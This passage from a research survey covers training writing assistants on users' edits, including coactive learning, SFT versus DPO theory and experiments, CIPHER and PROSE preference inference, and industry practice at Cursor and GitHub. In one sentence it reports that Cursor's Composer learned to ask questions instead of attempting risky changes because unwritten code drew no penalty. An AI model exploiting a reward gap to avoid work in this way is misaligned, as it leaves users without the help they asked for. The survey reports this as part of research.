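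If the slack term does not shrink over time, neither does its part of the bound, and dividing by α makes that part larger. Suppose a user in a hurry sends a mediocre draft unchanged. The gain is zero, so the slack must equal α times the regret, and dividing by α puts the whole regret back into the bound. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about drafts that people could have improved but didn't. It also assumes that utility is linear in the features. A user who prefers emails of about 50 words to longer or shorter ones violates this assumption if length is the only relevant feature.

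Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's actions amount to improvements, with data from 16 students who had each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the ranking, then compared the new ranking with the original using relevance judgments from five assessors. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, and most of the rest involved no change. The pattern held even for students whose search results the experimenters had secretly reversed. This is evidence from real people, though it concerns clicks rather than edits.

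Treating an improvement as a perfect answer can hurt a learner's performance. Jain and colleagues compared their perceptron with a method that does this, using robot paths that experts had rated from 1 to 5. They scored each method's top-ranked path on a scale where 1 is as good as the best available path. The perceptron averaged 0.89 on the checkout tasks and 0.85 on the household tasks, while the other method averaged 0.45 and 0.54, even though they had tuned it with the benefit of hindsight. They attribute its lower scores to the contradictions that build up when a learner treats every partial improvement as ideal.

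### From perceptrons to language models

Tucker and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear learners. In their theorem, any method that learns from pairs can be used instead of the perceptron, and its accumulated errors replace the term 2R‖w*‖√T. Each error is weighted by the difference in reward, so confusing two texts with nearly equal rewards adds little to the total. For a linear perceptron, the result reduces to the old bound. Nobody has a comparable formula for a neural network, so the theorem shows that the accumulated errors have to be small but doesn't guarantee that they will be.

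Tucker and colleagues' algorithm, CoRLL, was the first to apply coactive learning to language models. The model drafts a response and receives an improved one, then the algorithm adds the pair to its data and takes a DPO step. They tested it on summarising Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, acting as a helpful assistant with the 13-billion-parameter version, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

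Another language model, rather than a person, simulated the expert user. It was trained with DPO on existing preference data, and its DPO score served as the hidden reward. In one condition, it simulated an edit by rewriting the last 5 or 10 tokens of a summary, or the last 10 or 20 of an assistant's reply. In the other, it wrote several complete responses and returned the worst one that was still better than the draft.

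Rewards rose during training in both conditions, even when the expert changed only five tokens. Tucker and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models to the original ones. They did this only for the second condition, so these win rates don't measure learning from edits. The last column shows a model trained on ordinary comparisons between two of its own responses, where the better response was the one with the higher reward under the expert's reward function.

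| Task | CoRLL | CoRLL with wrong labels | Ordinary comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 67.4% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Helpful assistant | 58.8% | 58.9% | 54.4% |

The middle column comes from runs in which the "improved" response was sometimes worse than the draft. This happened more often as the model got better, and by the end of training the share of wrong labels exceeded 35% for summaries and 45% for the assistant. Surprisingly, the win rates hardly moved, even though labels that are wrong 50% of the time are no better than chance. The errors were mild, however. When none of the expert's responses beat the draft, the simulation returned the best of them, so the wrong labels mostly favored responses only slightly worse than the draft. Tucker and colleagues also added wrong labels deliberately in the film-review task, again choosing the response that fell short of the draft by the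 least, and found that the model still learned when about 40% of the labels were wrong. None of these tests included an error as large as a person cutting the one sentence that mattered.

Tucker and colleagues expect real edits to be more informative than their simulated ones, because people fix the worst words rather than the last ones, and that seems right. However, their simulated expert had a fixed objective of the same mathematical form that CoRLL fits. It also never edited text because the facts had changed, as a real user might when a meeting is rescheduled.

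### Where pushes and edits part ways

Robot designers have to name the features in advance. Jain and colleagues devised 75 for the motion of the arm and the object it carries, and more for pairs of objects. Nobody has such a list for prose. An email can sound too eager, bury its request in the fourth paragraph, or use a phrase that the recipient hates. DPO doesn't need a list, so it can learn preferences that no designer thought of, but it doesn't produce weights that an engineer can read. After the update for the coffee cup, an engineer could see that the weight on tilt had changed by mistake. After a DPO step on the email to Ana, the only practical way to find out what the model would now write to Professor Okafor is to have it write that email.

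Edits also differ from pushes in their timing. A push changes the rest of the robot's motion, and the person can feel within a second or two whether the robot responded correctly. If it overreacts, they can push it the other way. An edit comes after the draft is complete, and the user has usually finished with the email before the model learns anything. A wrong inference then goes unnoticed until a similar request comes along, perhaps weeks later. But the user, unlike someone pushing a moving arm, can take their time, reread the text and undo a slip before sending it.

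Text has no agreed counterpart to the formula that spreads a push smoothly along a path. Neighbouring sentences may be unrelated, while a change on page 1 can make a phrase on page 9 false. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) calls the task of updating everything that depends on an edit *revision propagation*. Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, tested it on synthetic scientific manuscripts. In one, the size of a dataset changes from 215 documents to 80, so the description "neither tiny nor sprawling" must change too. On indirect descriptions like this one, five language-model systems made between 15% and 70% of the necessary changes. Asking the best model to plan its revisions first reduced its share to 56%. The problem also arises in real papers, since 37% of the 199 recent ones that Kruthof checked contained a verbal claim that depended on a number.

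Tone is harder to judge than facts, which have right answers. If a user changes "delighted" to "happy" in the first line and leaves "thrilled" in the last, they may have overlooked "thrilled" or may want to end on a warmer note. The system could ask the user which they meant. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes an agent for technical descriptions that states its interpretation of an expert's correction, proposes matching changes elsewhere, and waits for approval at every step. This process suits a database of test descriptions better than a two-line email.

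Coactive learning can work without a spreading rule because it compares the two texts as they are. If the features are word counts, the leftover "thrilled" appears in both versions and cancels out. The learner then draws no false conclusion from the leftover word, though it may miss something it could have learned.

Finally, a robot has a planner that searches for the highest-scoring path, and step 1 of the proof depends on this search. In practice, even robots only approximate this search. Jain and colleagues sampled a set of possible paths and took the highest-scoring one. When users chose among five random paths instead of the top-ranked ones, the robot still learned, but more slowly.

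Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, showed that a weaker condition is enough. The system only has to produce output whose score under the current weights can't be raised by any single change of the kind the expert makes. The expert only has to make a series of small changes that each improve the output by some minimum amount. If the system also scores its own output above the expert's version before each update, the average number of changes the expert has to make falls towards zero. But in one experiment where the expert and the system used different kinds of changes, the expert still had some changes to make even with perfect weights.

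Language models may not meet even the weaker condition. They write an email one token at a time, so a one-word change to the finished email might raise its score under the model's own objective. CoRLL can draw several drafts and keep the one with the highest score. In the film-review task, three drafts worked better than one, but drawing more than three added little benefit. In the two larger tasks, Tucker and colleagues had the resources to draw only one.

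A model trained with DPO can also rank the edited version above the draft and still be more likely to write the draft. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times more likely to write the draft to Dr Lee than the edited version, and training reduces this ratio to 100. The edited version now ranks higher because the DPO score measures change relative to the reference model, but the trained model is still 100 times more likely to write the draft, with its "Dear Dr Lee".

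## How is a language model trained on edits?

A model can rank the email to Ana above its own draft and still write the draft, so the choice of training method matters. Misra and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) offer the most thorough comparison. They prove what each method can achieve if users edit in a certain way, then test SFT, DPO and two combinations of them on simulated edits. Studies of edits by real people are more scattered, and companies publish little about how they use the edits they collect.

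### Three signals in one edit

Each record consists of a request x, the model's draft y and the edited version y′. A developer uses n such records to train a new model π, starting from π_ref, the original model that wrote the drafts.

SFT looks for the model that maximises

(1/n) Σ log π(y′ | x)

which means making the edited texts as probable as possible. This is sensible if users fix everything that bothers them. If someone corrects the greeting to Ana but leaves "I hope this finds you well", SFT teaches the model the pleasantry along with the greeting.

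DPO maximises

(1/n) Σ log σ(β log[π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap in scores into a probability, and a larger β holds the new model closer to the original. DPO assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft, so the pleasantry left in both texts has little effect.

The remaining signal is the edit distance c, which Misra and colleagues treat as a cost. The developer first fits a function f that predicts how much editing a draft will need, by minimising

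(1/n) Σ (f(x, y) − c)²

and then uses reinforcement learning to find a model whose texts have a low predicted cost and stay close to what π_ref would write. This method assumes that the amount of editing reflects how bad the draft was, so it gives little weight to the wrong day in the draft to Dr Lee. It also ignores what the user wrote, because f learns from the draft and a single number.

A cost function fitted to limited data may badly underestimate the cost of unfamiliar texts, and reinforcement learning tends to steer the model towards those texts. Misra and colleagues therefore analyse a cautious method that gives each text the highest cost assigned by any function consistent with the data. They prove a result about this method but do not run it, because computing that maximum is impractical in general.

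### Why an edit can count as a comparison

The Bradley-Terry model behind DPO describes a person who compares two existing texts, but a user who makes an edit writes one of the two. Misra and colleagues connect the two cases with the balance equation from the previous section, in which users are more likely to turn y into y′ than the reverse, by the same factor that an ideal assistant is more likely to write y′ than y.

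The ideal assistant has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β)

Here c(x, y) is the average edit distance when users receive y.

A given pair of texts can enter the records in two ways. Either the model writes y and the user changes it to y′, or the model writes y′ and the user changes it to y. With q for the user's editing probabilities, as before, and leaving out x to save space, the share of cases in which y′ is the edited version is

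π_ref(y) q(y′ | y) / [π_ref(y) q(y′ | y) + π_ref(y′) q(y | y′)]

The balance equation lets us replace the ratio of the two q terms with the ratio of π*(y′) to π*(y). After substituting the formula for π*, the π_ref terms cancel, leaving

P(y′ preferred to y) = σ([c(x, y) − c(x, y′)]/β)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score of −c/β.

Suppose the original model is 10 times as likely to write the long email to Dr Lee as the short one, while the ideal assistant is twice as likely to write the short one. By the balance equation, users shorten the long email twice as readily as they lengthen the short one. The original model also writes the long email 10 times as often, so records of shortening outnumber records of lengthening by 20 to 1. The Bradley-Terry probability is 20/21, or about 0.95.

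In this theory, the score that DPO recovers is the expected amount of editing, so a text counts as better if people would change it less. The derivation assumes that the drafts come from π_ref, which is false if a developer trains a new model on edits to an old model's output. It also assumes that real users satisfy the balance equation, which is doubtful.

### What the theorems predict

SFT trains a model to write the texts that people end up with after editing the original model's drafts. If those texts fall short of the ideal, more data will not close the gap. To bound the gap, Misra and colleagues also assume that users have at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the ideal text. They prove that one round of editing then multiplies the distance between the model's texts and the ideal assistant's by at most 1 − γ. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities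 that the two assistants assign to any set of texts. If γ is 0.25, a distance of 0.8 falls to at most 0.6 after editing, and SFT with unlimited data reproduces those edited texts.

A developer can shrink the gap by collecting edits to the new model's drafts and training again. With plenty of data in each round, the distance in this example is at most 0.19 after five rounds. This guarantee is only useful when γ is reasonably large. A user choosing among a few stock replies may well pick the best one, but hardly anyone will type the exact ideal wording of a long email. When γ is tiny, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, though SFT might still do well in practice by learning texts that are nearly ideal.

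The guarantee for DPO does not depend on γ. With enough edits, DPO gets arbitrarily close to the ideal assistant, even if each edit is only a partial improvement. It needs more edits when the recorded pairs differ from the texts the trained model writes. For example, if the model starts writing one-line emails and the recorded pairs contain none, there is no data on whether it ranks them correctly.

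Learning from cost does not require the balance equation, but the original model must have written good texts at least occasionally, since f is given only drafts. The method also needs more data when the cost function is more complex, so it suits costs that follow a simple rule, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

The theorems therefore favour SFT when users fix nearly everything or the drafts are already close to ideal, and DPO when edits are partial but the pairs cover the relevant texts. They favour learning from cost when the pairs cover those texts poorly, but the original model writes some good drafts and the cost is simple. All three results are upper limits on error, so they suggest which method to try but don't prove it will beat the others.

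### Thorough and half-hearted users

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks from Gao and colleagues' work, writing emails and summarising articles. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. The articles came from four domains, and the simulated user had different preferences for each, such as a brief text, a second-person narrative or a show of emotion. The writing model was not given the preferences or the name of the domain.

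A "strong" user edited the draft to satisfy every preference for that domain, while a "weak" user picked only some of the preferences each time. Both would be happy with the same final text, but the weak user's edits approach it more slowly, which corresponds to a smaller γ. Each kind of user supplied 20,000 edits to summaries and 10,000 to emails. Every trained model then wrote 200 texts for a strong user, including the models trained on a weak user's edits.

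Misra and colleagues also tried two ways of combining the methods. *Early ensembling* trains one model on both objectives, with the SFT term multiplied by a constant λ. *Late ensembling* trains separate models with SFT, DPO and early ensembling, then chooses between them while real requests come in. For request number t, it picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α√(log t / N)

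where N is how often it has used that model. The second term favours models with few trials, so that one unlucky result does not rule a model out for good. The constant α sets how much the system explores.

The table gives the average edit distance per word of draft, so lower is better. The score exceeds 1 when there are more changes than words in the draft.

| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
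|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT on strong users' edits nearly halved the editing of summaries, but SFT on weak users' edits reduced it only slightly. The theory predicts this difference, although the 0.93 has an error of ±0.19 across three training runs. Misra and colleagues also tested the same models with Llama 3.3 70B as the user. In that test, SFT on weak edits scored 0.77, compared with 0.86 for no training and 0.49 for SFT on strong edits, so weak edits helped, but much less than strong ones.

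DPO did best on emails when the edits came from weak users, and tied with early ensembling when they came from strong users. On summaries, training with DPO on strong users' edits made the model worse than no training at all. The theory doesn't explain this result. DPO should cope with partial edits, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to do worse with complete ones. The same thing happened with the other simulated user, where DPO scored 0.97, worse than the untrained model's 0.85.

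Combining the methods clearly helped on summaries. Misra and colleagues compare worst cases by taking each method's largest shortfall from the best method across the four settings. It was 0.87 for DPO, 0.58 for SFT, 0.161 ± 0.01 for early ensembling and 0.159 ± 0.04 for late ensembling. The difference between the two ensembling methods is well within the error, although the paper presents late ensembling as the winner. With the other simulated user, the shortfalls were 0.096 ± 0.03 for early ensembling and 0.086 ± 0.02 for late ensembling, again too close to separate.

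Drafts from early ensembling also needed less editing on average than those from late ensembling in three of the four settings. Late ensembling did better only on emails with weak users, where early ensembling gained almost nothing over the untrained model. Late ensembling could therefore be a useful safeguard for a developer who doesn't know what kind of users to expect. But it requires running several models at once, and some users will receive drafts from the worse models while the system identifies the best one.

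Even the better models sometimes applied a preference in the wrong domain. Misra and colleagues give an example in which the early ensembling model should have written an inquisitive summary with foreshadowing and emojis. Instead, it wrote the summary as questions and answers, a format that belonged to another domain.

### Repeated text, and why imitation helps

Models trained with DPO or early ensembling tended to repeat themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit, and searching over training settings did not fix this. Misra and colleagues cut each output off once it began repeating 200 consecutive characters, and did the same for every method to keep the comparison fair. DPO's scores were therefore measured after this truncation. They also chose each method's settings by the probability the trained model assigned to held-out edits. This is SFT's training objective, so the settings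 chosen for DPO may not have been its best.

They don't diagnose the repetition, but DPO has a known weakness that could produce it. Its objective depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of two texts, and that gap can widen while both texts become less probable. Suppose the log-probability of the draft falls from −40 to −60 during training and that of the edited version falls from −45 to −50. The edited version has gained 15 relative to the draft, which improves the objective, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write it. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be nonsense.

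In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) link this problem to pairs whose two texts are very similar, as drafts and their edited versions often are. Annotators marked the passages they disliked in 277 answers by Llama 3.1 8B and gave reasons. The model then revised each answer one passage at a time, so neighbouring versions differed by one revision. When the researchers ran DPO on these pairs, training could end in what they call "catastrophic degeneration". Similarity can't fully explain the results of Misra and colleagues' experiment, though, because DPO did worse with edits from strong users, who presumably changed more of each summary than weak users did.

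CH-Wang and colleagues got good results with a variant of DPO designed for closely matched pairs. Four people compared the resulting models' answers, and their choices determined each model's Elo rating, the kind used in chess.

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the final revisions | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two answers | 1465 |
| Pairs of original and final revision | 1612 |
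| Pairs of neighbouring revisions | 1634 |

The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, but both did much better than ordinary comparisons. Marking passages took annotators only 9% longer than picking the better of two answers. SFT alone brought no improvement here, but both kinds of revision training started from the SFT model. The model wrote the revisions itself, so it was capable of producing them, which is less certain when a person writes them.

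An SFT term counteracts DPO's weakness because it directly raises the probability of the edited text. This may be why early ensembling worked so much better on summaries than either method alone. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, similarly found that preference training on human corrections of machine translations worked best after SFT on the same corrections.

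### Edits by translators, writers and clinicians

Translators were correcting machine output, a practice known as *post-editing*, long before language models could draft text for users, and research on it goes back at least to the early 1990s. Berger and colleagues argue that post-edits make good preference pairs because the translator intends the second text to be better than the first. People's choices between two translations are less dependable than post-edits, and earlier research had found them less reliable than ratings on a five-point scale.

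Translation companies have large archives of post-edits (human corrections to machine translations), but most are corrections to the output of systems that are now out of date. *StalePO* (2026) aims to train GPT-OSS 120B, a much newer model, on people's corrections to an older system's Hindi translations of 24,220 English passages. Turning the old system's output into the corrected text took an average of 0.426 edits per word, while turning the new model's output into the same text took 0.517. The translators had repaired the old wording rather than starting again. Similarly, *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that people's edited drafts stayed closer to the model's style than to their own.

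Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on an archive of post-edits to an older model's output pulls a new model back towards the older model's phrasing. The archive is also a misleading test. When *StalePO* rated translations by their similarity to the old post-edits, better translations scored lower because they departed further from the old wording.

The most detailed public work on edited prose concerns fiction and creative non-fiction. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 AI-written paragraphs, removing clichés, needless explanation and other faults. Chakrabarty and colleagues object to ordinary comparisons between two candidate texts because both may be bad.

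In a follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models for writing on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, with quality scores from 1 to 10. The best one agreed with human judgments on 74% of 4,729 pairs of texts, compared with 64% for OpenAI's o3, the strongest general-purpose model in the test.

Part of this success may come from recognising AI-written text. In the training pairs, the worse paragraph was always entirely AI-written and the better one always contained human writing. On comparisons between AI and human texts, the reward model scored 99.8% and a commercial AI detector scored 100%. On comparisons between two chatbot answers, judged by ordinary internet users, the reward model scored 51%, no better than guessing. But it had learned more than how to recognise AI text, because it scored 73% on held-out paragraphs from the editing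 project, where the detector scored 57%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained two models to edit as the writers had, by finding a weak phrase, proposing a replacement and inserting it. For each of 100 AI drafts, the appropriate model produced 20 edited versions, and the reward model filtered out any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining version and the highest-scoring one. On average, the draft ranked 2.26, the random version 2.09 and the highest-scoring version 1.58, where 1 is best. Imitating the writers' edits therefore improved the draft only a little, and most of the gain came from choosing among the results with a reward model that had also learned from edits.

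In paid editing, the person whose preferences guide an edit may also be different from the person who makes it. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), three to five annotators commented on each model response, and different annotators then edited it to follow the comments. The project trained one model to give feedback and another to carry it out. The annotators' edits show how to act on a criticism, but unlike the edits people make to their own emails, they don't show what the editor would have wanted.

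Real edits made at work are much harder to obtain. Jeong and colleagues, most of whom work or interned at Abridge, which makes software for drafting medical notes, had access to the company's private records. But no public dataset of this kind existed, so they simulated the edits for their training experiments, drawing the content from notes that clinicians had written. Through SFT on these edits, models learned to make unsupported statements, which lowered the accuracy score of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

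They then had another language model find and undo each unsupported change before training. This prevented most of the damage, and the summaries still came closer to what clinicians had written. Nurse practitioners checked the results for ten patients. For eight patients, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. For nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's.

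### What companies say about their products

Programming tools are the clearest commercial example, because a tool can check whether a programmer kept the code it wrote. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model Composer on how users respond. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects user interactions, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. In a live comparison, the model's changes stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

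Because the cycle is short, users are nearly always reacting to the current model, which avoids the problem with old post-edits. Jackson and colleagues do not give the full reward formula. They say that part of it depends on the changes the model makes to code, and that Composer at one point learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky changes, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. They don't say whether Composer is trained to imitate the code a programmer types in place of its own, or whether that code is used as half of a preference pair.

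GitHub has described how it trained a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next change. It first trained the model on pull requests, the finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model was too cautious, partly because finished changes omit the intermediate steps and contain few examples of when to leave code alone. A record with only a draft and its edited version also omits the intermediate steps. GitHub then recorded volunteers inside the company as they edited code, and supervised fine-tuning on those sessions worked better.

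Supervised fine-tuning could not teach the model what makes a suggestion bad, so GitHub added reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge. GitHub uses customers' reactions at a later stage, to compare finished models by how often people accept or hide their suggestions. It was still exploring the idea of adapting to each programmer's style. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a similar arrangement for another Copilot feature. There, GitHub tracks how many suggested characters people accept and keep, because the acceptance rate alone favours short, easy suggestions. The article doesn't mention training on customers' edits.

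GitHub has since widened the data it can train on. From 24 April 2026, it uses interactions from individual Copilot subscribers and free users unless they opt out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. Business and enterprise customers are exempt. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that the data include outputs "accepted or modified by the user". GitHub says training on Microsoft employees' interactions had already raised acceptance rates. The policy allows GitHub to train on modified code, but it doesn't specify whether GitHub uses SFT, preference pairs or some other method.

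The makers of email and document assistants do not seem to have published a comparable account of whether they train on users' edits, or how. No company appears to have published a comparison of SFT and DPO on its own customers' edits either, so the best evidence for choosing between the two methods still comes from language models simulating users.

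## Can the preference behind an edit be put into words?

SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To personalize a writing assistant this way, a company would have to train and store a separate set of changes for each user. Gao and colleagues also worry about safety, because developers test a model before releasing it and further training can make the test results obsolete. They instead leave the parameters unchanged and have a language model compare the draft with the edited version, describe what the user seems to prefer, and add that description to the prompt for a later email.

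### From an edit to the next draft

Gao and colleagues call the general setting PRELUDE and their algorithm for it CIPHER. In PRELUDE, each user request starts a new round, and the aim is to minimize the total edit distance over all rounds. CIPHER has five steps in each round.

1. It converts the request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the k past requests with the most similar vectors.
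2. It fetches the descriptions stored with those requests. If there are several, it asks the language model to combine them into one short phrase covering the preferences that come up most.
3. It puts this phrase into the prompt and writes the draft.
4. The user edits the draft. If the edit distance is above a threshold δ, CIPHER shows the language model both texts and asks about the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting". If the distance is at or below δ, CIPHER keeps the phrase it has just used.
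5. It stores the resulting description with the vector of the request.

A language model that sees two nearly identical texts will report that the user has no preferences, when the draft may have needed little editing because the description was right. The threshold prevents this mistake, but it also makes CIPHER treat every untouched draft as confirmation of the description. If a description contains an error that the user doesn't bother to fix, CIPHER stores the error again and may retrieve it later. Something like this may have happened in Gao and colleagues' test. For summaries of scientific abstracts, the simulated user wanted the style of a tweet, with emojis. By round 20, CIPHER's description also mentioned bullet points, which this user had never asked for, and it still mentioned them in round 193.

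### One edit, two next emails

Suppose CIPHER handles the email to Dr Lee. It has no history yet, so it writes the draft without a description. The user turns the draft into the short message to Ana. The edit distance is 19 words, well above any sensible threshold, so the language model has to explain the edit in a short phrase. It could reasonably answer "brief and direct" or "casual and conversational".

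The next request is again the email asking Professor Okafor for a paper. CIPHER has only one description in store, so it retrieves that one, however little the two requests have in common. The drafts might look like this:

| Stored description | Next email |
|---|---|
| Brief and direct | Dear Professor Okafor, could you please send me a copy of your paper? Thank you. |
| Casual and conversational | Hi there! I came across your paper last week and it sounds great. Any chance you could send me a copy when you get a minute? No rush at all! |

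Both descriptions fit the edit, and CIPHER doesn't check one against the other. How a learner could choose between them is a separate problem. A description that combined them would again produce "Hi, can you send me your paper?", the perceptron's earlier mistake.

Now suppose the user is informal only with friends and CIPHER has stored "brief and direct". The polite email to Professor Okafor suits them, so they send it unchanged and CIPHER stores "brief and direct" again. The next email to Ana will probably still open with "Dear Dr Lee". After the user has fixed that greeting a few times, the history will contain descriptions of both kinds, and each new draft will depend on which ones CIPHER retrieves.

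CIPHER retrieves descriptions of preferences from similar past requests, but that similarity may have little to do with what the preference depends on. A request to invite a stranger to a budget meeting on Thursday looks a lot like a request to invite Ana, even if the user's preference depends on who is being invited. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that when an encyclopedia article was about a film, CIPHER sometimes retrieved descriptions meant for film reviews.

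### How much editing it saved in 2024

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries of five kinds of document and on emails written from four kinds of notes, with 200 rounds per task. The simulated user had a different preference for each kind, such as brief summaries with bullet points for encyclopedia articles. CIPHER was not told which kind of document it had received.

GPT-4 both wrote the drafts and simulated the user. As the user, it first answered yes or no to whether the draft suited the preference, and edited the draft only if the answer was no. Without that question, it edited every draft, even those that already suited the preference.

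The table shows the average number of tokens the simulated user changed per text. Where the method retrieves past rounds, it retrieves five.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One description, inferred from the first five edits | 326 | 123 |
| One description, updated from all past edits | 290 | 134 |
| Similar past edits shown in the prompt | 193 | 162 |
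| The same, with the preference stated before writing | 204 | 121 |
| CIPHER, similarity computed with MPNet | 165 | 50 |
| CIPHER, similarity computed with BERT | 179 | 42 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

MPNet and BERT are older language models that turn text into vectors. The best version of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using a single description for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, presumably because a model told to write for children does so even when the user wants notes from an encyclopedia. These results are from 2024 and used a model that has long been surpassed, so the ranking of the methods is more informative today than the size of the differences.

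The emails improved most, even though CIPHER retrieved descriptions from the right kind of notes only 25% to 27% of the time. Picking at random among the four kinds would achieve 25%, so the improvement didn't come from recognising the kind of email. For summaries, the figure was between 66% and 82%. The email result is therefore weak evidence on whether CIPHER can learn that someone writes differently to friends and to colleagues.

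Gao and colleagues read through the failures on summaries and found that inferring the preference from the two texts went wrong more often than retrieving or combining descriptions. The language model often left out "brief" or "short sentences", and often failed to detect that the user had changed the text to address the reader as "you". Combining descriptions also made them vaguer. If some retrieved descriptions included "second-person narrative" and others only "narrative", the combined description often left out "second-person".

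People took part only in small checks. In one, three people edited 20 summaries to match a preference the researchers gave them, without knowing how each summary was produced. On average, each person changed 211 tokens across the summaries written with CIPHER's descriptions and 98 across those written with the true descriptions.

### Learning from texts the user wrote alone

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, object to learning from edits because the learner gets no further signal once a draft is acceptable. It therefore can't distinguish a draft that meets 65% of the user's preferences from one that meets them all.

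The draft also influences what the user writes, an effect called *anchoring*. In their example, an assistant has wrongly concluded that the user likes questions and answers, and summarises an article about hot dogs in that form. The simulated user, who wants a text for young children, simplifies the language and calls the food "yummy" but keeps the questions. When the same user summarises the article from scratch, it includes no questions. A learner that sees only the edited version could take the questions as evidence that the user likes them, when they were there because of the assistant's mistake.

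They also show why edit distance is a poor guide to style. Two haikus about hot dogs, written from identical prompts, were 17 tokens apart, but one of them was only 16 tokens from an ordinary sentence about hot dogs.

The PROSE method starts from a text the user wrote alone. The language model does the same task using its current description of the user, compares the two texts, revises the description and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the descriptions it has tried into components such as "use emojis", checks each one against earlier texts by the same user, and drops those without enough support. In one test, this removed "include metric prefixes explicitly", which fitted only one article. It also removed "use rhetorical questions sparingly" for a user who liked rhetorical questions and used them more freely than that.

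Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on PLUME, a benchmark from an earlier paper, *PREDICT* (2024). PLUME keeps PRELUDE's two tasks but replaces the preferences with ones that a model would not satisfy by default, such as writing "&" for "and" or summarising an article as a screenplay. GPT-4o plays the user and writes its own text instead of editing. A language model then rates, from −2 to 2, how clearly the assistant's text shows each component of the preference. It also rates how closely the inferred description matches the true one. The table gives averages over four writing models.

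| In the prompt | Text follows the preference | Description matches the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 | 0 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 | 1.44 |
| The same method with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 | 1.49 |
| Examples of the user's texts | 1.37 | – |
| PROSE's description and examples | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| The true preference | 1.83 | 3.87 |

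On a scale where 0% is the score without any information and 100% is the score with the true preference, PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER. About 21 of those points came from better-worded prompts. The other 12 came from repeated revision and checking, with checking adding less than 2.

PROSE's descriptions led to much better texts than CIPHER's, but were hardly any closer to the true preference. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues noticed that the language models had trouble naming an overall style. For a user who wanted the style of a tweet, a model would write "use emojis for emphasis" and "use 1-2 specific hashtags". Such instructions can produce something close to a tweet without mentioning tweets.

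Showing the model examples of the user's texts worked better on average than PROSE, especially for preferences about form. PROSE did better on preferences about tone, such as "be sharply critical", and needed about a tenth as much text in the prompt. Combining the two worked best. When 16 people compared the results, they preferred the combination to examples alone 69% of the time, and to CIPHER 92% of the time.

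Learning from texts that users write alone is difficult because people use a writing assistant to avoid writing them. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that 30 people edited summaries quite differently from a simulated user. Gröner and Chiou expect anchoring to be stronger in people, but warn that making them write from scratch would spoil the experience. An assistant could learn from emails that the user sent before they had it. These emails come without drafts to compare them with, but PROSE suggests that the language model can write its own version for comparison. The result improved by about 4 points on the percentage scale when the model compared the user's text with its own attempt at the same task, rather than reading the user's text alone. The user never saw that attempt, so it could not have influenced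 them.

### Adding a preference inside the model

A description in the prompt is not the only way to apply a preference without retraining. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *steering vector* for a formal tone is the average activation over formal texts minus the average over texts that aren't formal:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

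While the model writes, the program adds αv to the activations in one layer, where α sets the strength. The robot's update rule also subtracts the features of one behaviour from those of another, but it uses the difference to change the robot's weights, whereas steering adds it to the model's activations.

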